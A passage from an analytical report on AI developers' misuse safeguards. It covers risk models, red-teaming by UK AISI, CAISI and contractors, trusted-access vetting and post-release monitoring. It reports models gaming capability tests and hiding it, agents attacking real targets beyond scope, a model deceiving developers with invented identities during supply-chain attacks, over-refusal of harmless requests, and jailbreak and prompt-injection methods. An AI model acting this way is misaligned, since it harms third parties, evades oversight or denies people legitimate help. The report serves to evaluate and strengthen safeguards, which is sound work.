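Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) is the distribution of time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. The model's contribution to risk, called uplift, is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no AI model.

The safeguards affect p(t) by delaying the attacker. Suppose that an attacker makes Q requests per day and needs time E(r) to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then

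p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

With safeguards, an attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and the attacker uses two a day. With an unprotected model, it takes 30 days. If the attacker first spends 50 hours, or about six working days, finding a universal jailbreak, and it keeps working, the project takes 36 days. If the developer fixes the jailbreak twice and the attacker has to find two more, at 50 hours each, the project takes 49 days. The benefit depends on how many of the people willing to spend 30 days would not spend 49. If a fifth of them would give up, the safeguards prevent roughly a fifth of the successes.

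No red team can measure that fraction, and most of the other inputs are also guesses.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts, damage, attackers' patience, chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model, requests per day | Expert judgement informed by capability tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-teaming, extrapolated and adjusted for bans |

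The number of attempts and the damage are both multipliers in the risk estimate, so a tenfold error in either produces a tenfold error in the estimate, however good the red-teaming is. Clymer and colleagues call their approach a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that developers can choose cautious versions of them. One assumption is that attackers ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards.

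The model is still useful because developers must state their guesses to use it, and critics can change a guess and see whether the conclusion still holds. It can also show how quickly a developer must respond. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely, and the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that needs a month to respond would be fast enough. But this result comes from example inputs, and the paper leaves threats that need only a few days as an open problem. The method is therefore better suited to a long biological weapons project than to many cyberattacks.

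The safety case also depends on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. In the example, the evidence is the developer's procedures and the low likelihood that an outsider would be both able and motivated to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biological classifiers for eleven months because of one of the company's own software settings, and a red team attacking the public product would not have discovered the problem.

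## Testing by government institutes and contracted red teams

Developers also ask outsiders to attack their safeguards. Some testers work for governments, mainly at UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others work for private companies that the developer hires, or take part in bug bounties. Outsiders have less reason than employees to want the model to pass, but they can examine little of the system unless the developer gives them access.

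### How developers arrange the tests

The institutes depend on voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says OpenAI was among the first companies to sign one with each institute. UK AISI later announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing in May 2026. Voluntary agreements give an institute little leverage because a developer that dislikes its findings can offer less access next time.

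The developer usually decides what counts as a failure. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse as OpenAI's policies define it. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave its contractors the same example tasks it had used for Fable 5. Such tests can show whether the safeguards do what the developer intended, but not whether the policy allows too much. Anthropic let UK AISI choose its own cyber tests for Opus 5, but those measured the model's abilities rather than its safeguards.

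Testers often get an unfinished version of the model. UK AISI tested early checkpoints of Opus 5, and Anthropic's contractors attacked an earlier snapshot than the one it released. Anthropic is confident that the contractors' results hold for the final model because its safeguards generally work the same way across snapshots. That is probably right. But the first stage of its cyber safeguards uses the model's internal activations, and OpenAI trains similar classifiers separately for each model because activations differ between models. A short test of the final version would show whether the results still hold.

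The time available for testing also varies widely. UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards for months, while staff at the contractor 10a Labs spent about 16 hours on Opus 5.

Governments fund the institutes, but developers hire the private companies. A company that wants more work from a developer may be reluctant to embarrass that developer, though the company also needs a reputation for finding flaws. Bug bounties avoid this problem by paying only for successful attacks, but participants usually get less access.

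A reader can't interpret a test result without knowing whether the safeguards were on. A test with the safeguards off can show how much depends on them, but not how well they work.

| Tester | Model or product | Safeguards during the test | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (2025) | Prototypes, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | On, with some parts switched off at times | Biological safeguards |
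| CAISI (2025) | ChatGPT agent | On | Product security |
| Four private companies (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | On, with feedback on what they blocked | Resistance to jailbreaks |
| SecureBio (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | Off for capability tests, on for refusal tests | Capability and refusals |
| Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan (2026) | Claude Opus 5 | On | Cyber safeguards |
| UK AISI (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber classifiers off | The model's own behaviour |
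| UK AISI (2026) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Off | Cyber capability |

### UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again.

OpenAI gave the testers much more than a customer gets, including

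- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- helpful-only versions of the models
- its internal guidance on biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations.

It also switched off account bans and sometimes individual safeguards so that UK AISI could examine the remaining ones separately. Access to a monitor's reasoning makes an attack much easier to improve. If the reasoning shows that the monitor blocked a request only because of one phrase, the tester knows which phrase to change.

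UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It found universal jailbreaks against the monitors, both by hand and with automated methods. It also found configuration errors in OpenAI's products that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. In response, OpenAI changed its products, fixed its policy enforcement and retrained some classifiers.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI concluded the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many moderation flags. So UK AISI could apparently still find universal attacks after months of repairs. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably trigger enough flags to be banned before finishing one.

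That is a plausible prediction, but the test did not check it because bans were turned off. Bans also offer no protection against attacks that exploit configuration errors like the ones UK AISI found, since those attacks triggered no flags. OpenAI fixed the errors it knew about, but it did not publish how serious each of the dozen or so reports was, how many remained open, or how long the last universal attack took to develop.

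UK AISI's own figures also show progress. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, summarizes two years of the institute's tests. The time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. If the earlier model took ten minutes, the later one would take just under seven hours, still less than a day's work for an expert. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, and protection varied between companies.

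### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could let an outsider take it over, rather than for ways a user could misuse it. CAISI's experts had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product.

The testers found two previously unknown flaws but at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

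CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. OpenAI doesn't mention whether CAISI attacked the repaired product. A retest would matter because the original protections had also seemed to make the flaws harmless until CAISI found a way around them. The case also supports testing the whole product, because separate tests of the software and the model could have missed an attack that relied on weaknesses in both.

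### What contracted testers found

Four private companies, which OpenAI does not name, tried to jailbreak Astra before its release. They used a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

Those criteria are fairly demanding, because a jailbreak has to both produce behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block and leave the model able to do the task well. A jailbreak that got forbidden help from a much weakened model might therefore not count. OpenAI uses ExploitBench to measure how much cybersecurity ability the model loses. It doesn't report how many hours the companies spent or how many attempts they made, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the success rate.

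OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing these when it published the system card. Its red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, and one measured part of the search used about 200,000 GPU-hours. The four companies may have missed these jailbreaks, or the jailbreaks may not have met the criteria. Either way, their failure to find a qualifying jailbreak with limited access is weaker evidence than it first appears. UK AISI's access in 2025 was closer to that of OpenAI's own staff.

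SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

| SecureBio's refusal test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Answered harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra answered about half as many harmful requests as Sol but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI's own biology test shows a smaller rise in unnecessary refusals, from 1.1% to 2.2%, which the company calls a slight regression. The card's overview mentions only a general improvement in both kinds of error.

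SecureBio's 82.9% is also well below OpenAI's own scores of 97% for dual-use biology requests and 99.8% for severe ones. OpenAI tested the model alone, while SecureBio's version had safeguards, so the lower score probably reflects different questions or grading. SecureBio may think Astra should refuse some requests that OpenAI's policy allows. In its assessment of Sol, SecureBio also noted that the answers a model does give vary substantially in risk, so the percentages do not measure how much harm those answers could do.

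Gray Swan tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection with 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for Sol. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts only 3.1% of the time. The two tests used different attacks, so neither figure is wrong, but Gray Swan's better reflects an attacker who can try repeatedly.

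Three companies attacked the safeguards on Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan's automated attacker never succeeded. Trajectory Labs completed one task in about 100 hours, using prompts tailored to that task, but found no new universal jailbreak. Anthropic does not expect the method to work readily on other tasks. 10a Labs completed no tasks in 16 hours, and its automated attacker had not succeeded by the time Anthropic published the card.

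These are good results, but the human testing was brief. By the rule of three, finding no new universal jailbreak in 100 hours is consistent with a rate of one every 33 hours. Red-teamers needed an average of 27 hours to break one generation of Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions, so Trajectory Labs could have missed a similar weakness.

Hours of human red-teaming may also become a less useful measure of safeguards, because an attacker with an automated tool needs computing power more than patience or skill. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems".

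### Tests with the safeguards off

Most of UK AISI's results on named models concern what the models can do without safeguards. The institute often uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed one range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 2 of 10 attempts. Opus 5 later completed the same range in 8 of 10. In a similar range with basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model.

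UK AISI published results from a harder cyber range, Zero Energy, on December 1, 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the range has no planted attack route, so the model must find its own. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. Twelve successes in a row imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

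The conditions favoured the models. The network was small and had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models access to internal systems from the start. UK AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber requests. This response does not contradict the result. If a successful attack costs $168 in computing, the safeguards are the main obstacle for many would-be attackers. The Zero Energy test did not examine how strong those safeguards are.

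Models can also distort capability tests by cheating. UK AISI found that every model it checked for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a mistake in the test may seem more capable than it is, so testers have to check how it succeeded.

Testing without safeguards can also be dangerous. In a 2026 cyber evaluation, UK AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol running without its cyber classifiers. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

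UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that this combination made the attacks "entirely unsurprising". His criticism is fair, because UK AISI could have measured the models' abilities without letting them reach real targets. UK AISI has since described changes to the security of its tests, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access.

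### Where the accounts differ

Anthropic concludes in the Opus 5 system card that the model's cyber capabilities fall short of Mythos 5's. The card also reproduces, word for word, UK AISI's finding that the two models performed similarly on the institute's cyber evaluations. Much of the difference comes from what each organization tested. Anthropic gave the most weight to turning software flaws into working attacks, and on one such test Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. UK AISI measured how well the models moved through weakly defended networks and found Opus 5 about as good as Mythos 5.

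Both descriptions are accurate, but they suggest different levels of concern. A company with a poorly protected network would learn more from UK AISI's description. Readers can compare them only because Anthropic printed the institute's text instead of paraphrasing it.

There is a sharper disagreement about Astra. OpenAI had presented it as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In one supporting test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target they were not supposed to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did.

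UK AISI also tested Astra before release and published its results on September 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed supply-chain attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to specify that only certain local systems were in scope.

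The cyber classifiers were off, so the 29.2% does not measure how often OpenAI's safeguards fail. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. The figure reflects Astra's capability as well as its willingness to break rules, because it counts completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. UK AISI did find that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models.

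The comparison is also harder to interpret because Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this reply as approval. Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Even so, the result is a good reason to let outsiders design their own tests. OpenAI's test covered two planted targets in an unusual kind of hacking problem, and the company acknowledged that it gave limited evidence about other tasks. When UK AISI tested the two models in a different situation, their ranking reversed.

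### Who writes the summary

UK AISI and the developers both publish accounts of the institute's work, but on different subjects. UK AISI's blog posts about named models mostly cover capabilities or behaviour, while its posts about safeguards more often describe methods or refer to unnamed systems. A July 2026 post, for example, covers attacks on the internal monitors of "frontier AI companies". The public therefore depends largely on the developer for information about a particular product's safeguards, and the developer has an interest in emphasizing improvements. In its account of the 2025 biological tests, OpenAI describes in detail the access it gave and the repairs it made, but gives little information about the attacks that still worked.

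The argument for this arrangement is that developers can give testers deeper access if the testers keep what they learn confidential. OpenAI is unlikely to show an outsider its monitors' reasoning if the outsider can publish it, and publishing a working universal jailbreak is dangerous until the developer has fixed it. An institute that insisted on publishing everything might have to test the public product like any other customer. It would then be more independent but would probably find less. OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI's special access let it find failures that would be much harder for ordinary attackers to discover.

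This is a strong reason to keep the attacks secret, but not to withhold all the results. A developer could let the institute publish how many serious flaws it found, how long each took to find, how many remained unfixed at release, and whether it had retested the repairs. Publishing this would give attackers little help in breaking the safeguards. Anthropic set a useful precedent by printing UK AISI's text unedited, though that text is about the model's capabilities, where less needs to be kept secret.

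Institutes do not need a developer's cooperation to test a model whose weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and publicly reported that it trailed the leading closed American models. But independent access is less useful for judging an open-weight model's safeguards, since users can try to remove them.

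## Trusted access programs and account controls

Red-teaming usually tests the version of a model that everyone can use. Developers who give vetted specialists trusted access can set stricter limits for everyone else without stopping legitimate work. Their argument that the safeguards are sufficient then depends less on what the model refuses and more on who is using it.

OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5, for biological research. It treats the model as High in biology and offers it only to approved organizations. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls trusted access the "primary safeguard" and explains that the model was trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a weapon, but it runs without the automated monitors that block dangerous answers in OpenAI's main products.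 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved this plan, finding that it sufficiently mitigated the risk of severe harm.

Jailbreak tests are of limited use in judging that verdict, because approved users can get most kinds of advanced biological help without a jailbreak. It matters much more whether OpenAI approves the right organizations and whether those organizations control their own staff.

### What vetted users get

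OpenAI's program for cybersecurity specialists is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves.

In August, OpenAI introduced two main tiers of access in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives defenders the company's general models without the filters that normally block many cybersecurity requests, though OpenAI still monitors their use. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cyber work, which refuse far fewer requests.

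OpenAI has published how often its models complete different kinds of work with and without Blue access. A proof-of-concept exploit is a working demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw.

| Work | Model | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
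| Cyber red-teaming | GPT-6 Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced cyber requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Ordinary users of Astra therefore get almost no help with exploits. OpenAI could hardly impose such a strict default if security professionals had no way around it. Blue users get most of the help that ordinary users are refused, and OpenAI noted on September 1 that the Astra results it was publishing reflected what the model can do with Blue access. Among these users, vetting and monitoring have to prevent much of the misuse that refusals prevent among everyone else.

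Even with Blue, Astra fully completes only 3.5% of the advanced requests, which include bypassing logins and chaining several exploits. With Red, GPT-5.6-Cyber completes 95.0% of them. OpenAI judged that model High in cybersecurity, not Critical, but released it before publishing its system card. The announcement did not state that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks and argued that defenders needed access despite them. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one OpenAI made for Rosalind.

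Anthropic reorganized its equivalent program, which had offered a single level of access for Opus and Sonnet models, in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three levels of access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Penetration testing, exploit development | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
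| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. The program changes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester's requests about biology still go through the normal classifiers. Anthropic describes the work each tier permits but, unlike OpenAI, doesn't report completion rates, so it is hard to tell how much more users can do in a higher tier.

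The new tiers also widened access to the Mythos models. In June, Mythos 5 was available by invitation only. By October, every tier included its successor, Mythos 5.1, so an independent researcher with an ordinary paid plan could apply for it. A separate program covers access to the model's biological abilities. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that the US government helped write that program.

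### From application to removal

Applicants to OpenAI's cyber program describe their organization and work, then go through an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, the kind banks run on new clients. Anthropic requires a physical ID and may ask for a live selfie. An organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

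An identity check establishes who someone is but not what they intend to do. Its main benefit may come later, because it makes a user easier to trace and a ban harder to evade. For higher tiers, Anthropic therefore also asks for evidence of the applicant's work. A penetration testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs

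- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year.

Anthropic wants evidence that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These requirements should stop a casual impostor, but a well-funded group could still set up a real company and wait a year.

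In biology, OpenAI vets only organizations. An applicant that wants to use OpenAI's general models for sensitive research must have a purpose consistent with its institution's mission, according to the company's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. For the Rosalind model, OpenAI also reviews how the applicant governs its research and whether it can control access to the model safely.

Approved customers then accept special terms. OpenAI's cyber customers may give access only to their own staff, and only for defensive and authorized work. They must report suspected misuse immediately, and most of them must cover third-party claims if someone breaks the terms, without the usual limit on their liability. Unlimited liability gives a legitimate company a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it would probably not deter someone who planned to cause mass harm.

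Developers continue to monitor users after approving them, but this is harder than monitoring ordinary users because penetration testers routinely ask for things that would otherwise be warning signs, such as working exploits. The monitor has to determine whether the tester has permission to attack that particular target, which may not be clear from the conversation. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance.

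Anthropic also normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but organizations already exempt from retention for Mythos or Fable models can use the program without data retention. For now, only exempt organizations can join on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which Anthropic sells its models, because Bedrock doesn't support the human review of automated safety flags that Anthropic requires by default. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the retained data in cloud infrastructure they control.

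Anthropic and OpenAI can both withdraw access at their own discretion. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days. In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, however, a support reply said that OpenAI could not override a failed verification or give details of the reason, and that it allowed no retries or appeals.

Anthropic's rule is fairer to honest applicants but gives dishonest ones more chances. If each dishonest application had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who applied ten times would have about a 40% chance of getting in. Anthropic can reduce this risk by linking applications from the same person, which is easier if its identity checks are good.

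### Controls on ordinary accounts

Most users never apply for trusted access, but developers can still treat them differently based on their behavior. OpenAI sets risk thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, and an account that reaches one may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. Repeated attempts to chain exploits, for example, can count against a user even if no single request would justify a ban.

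OpenAI can respond by monitoring the account more closely, blocking more of its requests, suggesting that the user apply for trusted access, removing access to advanced abilities, or suspending or banning the user. It also trained Astra to refuse most cyber requests that have both harmless and harmful uses when they come from higher-risk accounts. The monitors examine more context for these accounts, which should make it harder to hide a harmful project by splitting it across several conversations.

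Restricting only risky accounts is a sensible alternative to restricting every user, but it depends on how accurately OpenAI identifies those accounts. Astra scored 97.7% for safe responses under the stricter biology standard. That figure measures the model's answers, not how many dangerous users OpenAI fails to flag or how many harmless ones it restricts. OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" and expects it to affect some legitimate defenders.

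The controls also depend on OpenAI recognizing the same person over time. This is difficult when another company builds an app on OpenAI's API, because thousands of people may use the app through that company's single account. OpenAI lets these customers attach a safety identifier to each user's requests, so that it can restrict one person without cutting off the whole app. The system card presents the identifier as optional. Without it, OpenAI may have to choose between restricting the whole app and leaving the harmful user's access in place.

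OpenAI's identity checks for API customers have had a similar limitation. The analyst Litan pointed out in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that OpenAI was verifying organizations, not individual users.

Bans are important to OpenAI's argument because it expects an attacker developing a universal jailbreak to trigger enough flags to lose the account. In the part of Astra's card on enforcement, OpenAI does not explain how it stops a banned user from returning. Suppose an attacker is banned ten times while working on a jailbreak. The bans delay the attacker by ten hours if opening a new account takes an hour, but by a month if each new account requires another verified identity that takes three days to obtain. The same monitoring can therefore offer very different protection depending on how hard it is for a banned user to return.

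### What the public can learn about vetting

OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more about their rules than about how well the rules work. OpenAI's cards for Astra and Rosalind, its Daybreak announcement and Anthropic's program page do not report how many applicants the company admitted or refused, or how many members had their access revoked. None of these documents reports a test of the vetting itself, and Astra's card does not give the number of banned accounts.

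OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI says they meaningfully reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards, but readers have almost no information about how much they reduce it.

Publishing the counts would help, though they would be hard to interpret. A high refusal rate could mean that the vetting is strict, or that many people filled in the form badly. It would be more informative for a developer to hire testers to apply with invented companies or borrowed credentials, much as it already hires people to attack its classifiers. If it refused all of 100 such applications, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3% on the admission rate for similar attempts.

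Vetting that is sufficient for a small pilot may also become insufficient as the program grows, even if the checks stay the same. Suppose that one applicant in 10,000 wants to cause severe harm and that vetting stops nine in ten of them. With 1,000 applicants, the developer has about a 1% chance of admitting such a person. With a million, it would admit about ten. OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to expand their programs, so they should reassess the risk as they do.

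In one documented case outside these programs, vendors inadequately screened contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological classifiers in place. This failure is a good reason to want evidence that vetting works, not just a description of the rules.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker who can't pass the vetting may be able to steal the account of someone who has. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised trusted identities. Since September 1, the company has required individual Daybreak members to protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a physical device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Members who don't comply go back to standard access.

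Anthropic's response includes limiting how long stolen credentials work. Defense Access members must currently replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. If theft is equally likely at any point in that period, a thief can use a stolen key for three and a half days on average. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys and will require login methods that resist phishing.

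Short-lived keys would be a strong defence against a project that needs months of help, but they are less reassuring in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Astra took 41 hours in total to develop an attack on the official version of a hardened browser, so a few days of access to a comparable model could be enough.

Hardware keys and expiring credentials do little against an employee who has legitimate access and misuses it. The developers mostly rely on their customers to manage this risk. OpenAI requires biology customers to have insider-risk controls, including a named person who oversees access, and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team Access and allows only members of the team named in the application to use it.

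Anthropic enforces some of its rules through software. For example, if an organization exceeds its limit on Red Team users, Anthropic cuts off all of the organization's workspaces until it is back within the limit. For other rules, such as those on background checks, Anthropic relies on the customer's attestation. Access can also be broader than the work requires, because Defense Access on Anthropic's Team plans applies to every user in the organization, including those who do no security work.

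Insiders are a particular concern for Rosalind because it has no real-time blocking. OpenAI can detect suspicious use and revoke access, but this helps only if the user needs more answers.

### Resellers and partners' products

OpenAI prohibits cyber customers from sharing or selling their access without its written consent. But it also wants its models to reach more defenders, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that approved partners can build the models into security products and managed services. OpenAI may never have vetted the people who benefit from those products.

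Anthropic decides which services an approved company can offer based on how much control the end customer has over the model. In a managed service, the approved company's staff operate the model, and the customer sees only finished work that those staff have reviewed. This carries fairly little extra risk, because the customer can't give the model instructions. Anthropic has also begun to accept applications for products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet allow products that let customers write their own prompts.

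These distinctions make sense, but a fixed product can still be dangerous if it accepts any target. For example, an attacker could point a scanner that finds and confirms flaws at someone else's network. Anthropic could catch this problem in its review because it asks applicants to say who will use the product and how customers will interact with it. It approves each service or product separately and treats unapproved use as grounds for removal.

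### Who gets left out

Strict defaults hinder defenders who don't have trusted access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have had high refusal rates across frontier models. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused a request for help understanding malware that targeted Claude Code itself and directed the user to the verification program.

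Large organizations can usually apply more easily than small ones because they are more likely to have security certificates, compliance staff and an established red team. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers, however skilled they are. OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Red, which is fairer to independent researchers but leaves OpenAI with no employer to hold responsible.

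Access also depends on location. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery and life* reports that OpenAI initially limited Rosalind to enterprise customers in the United States. OpenAI's later plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities, according to the company's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI has also said it is restricting cyber access in high-risk jurisdictions.

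The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives unusually frank reasons for turning organizations away. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the model's abilities to another use, and whether local law could force an organization to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These risks are real, but an honest foreign company could be turned away because of laws it can do little about.

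OpenAI and Anthropic both reply that access will widen as their safeguards improve. OpenAI says it expected Astra's initial restrictions to cause more friction than it intends them to cause in the long run. Anthropic gives qualifying applicants access to a lower tier while it considers them for a higher one, and says it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, including organizations abroad.

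The delay also harms security. OpenAI's main argument for Daybreak is that defenders have less and less time to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. If so, a small hospital or a foreign electricity company that can't get access may remain vulnerable for longer, and attackers may prefer such targets.

Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, but organizations from Project Glasswing, one of its earlier access programs, move into that tier without new approval for current models. Anthropic presumably knows these organizations well, and interrupting their work could leave systems less secure. However, the models have become more capable since some of these organizations joined, so their original approval is weaker evidence that they should have access to the newest models.

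## Monitoring and repair after release

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect some attackers to get past their refusals, classifiers and vetting. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company tries to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down successful attacks quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so an attacker who completes one step can still fail at another.

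Monitoring and repair support the argument only if the developer can notice the misuse, confirm it and close the gap before the attacker has enough help. A one-week response may be fast enough to interrupt a biological weapons project that takes months, but not to stop someone who needs a single working exploit.

### From detection to escalation

A real-time classifier has to return a result while the user waits. Offline monitoring examines conversations afterwards, so the developer can use larger, slower models and look for patterns across several conversations, but it has to keep records to do this. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, and says the policy does real harm to its relationship with customers. Many of the weapons projects Anthropic worries about last longer than 30 days, so investigators who catch an attacker late may see only the end of the project,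 unless Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for longer.

Automated systems pass some of what they flag to human reviewers. Threat intelligence can find misuse that the monitors miss, for example when contractors discover a jailbreak for sale. OpenAI also tests whether its monitors would flag the conversations its investigators discover. In 2025, Anthropic planned a similar check, running its monitors on traffic from its bug bounty. This is a good way to measure detection because the company already knows the participants are attacking.

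Developers usually adjust or retrain their classifiers after confirming a jailbreak. Anthropic's response depends partly on whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, and how much a repair would inconvenience legitimate users.

The last step is to tell the authorities. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard lists "the ability to escalate to law enforcement when appropriate" only as an example of a useful technique. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic goes further and promises to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the repaired safeguards so that officials can test them. It promises to do this quickly but sets no deadline.

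### Finding ten conversations in a million

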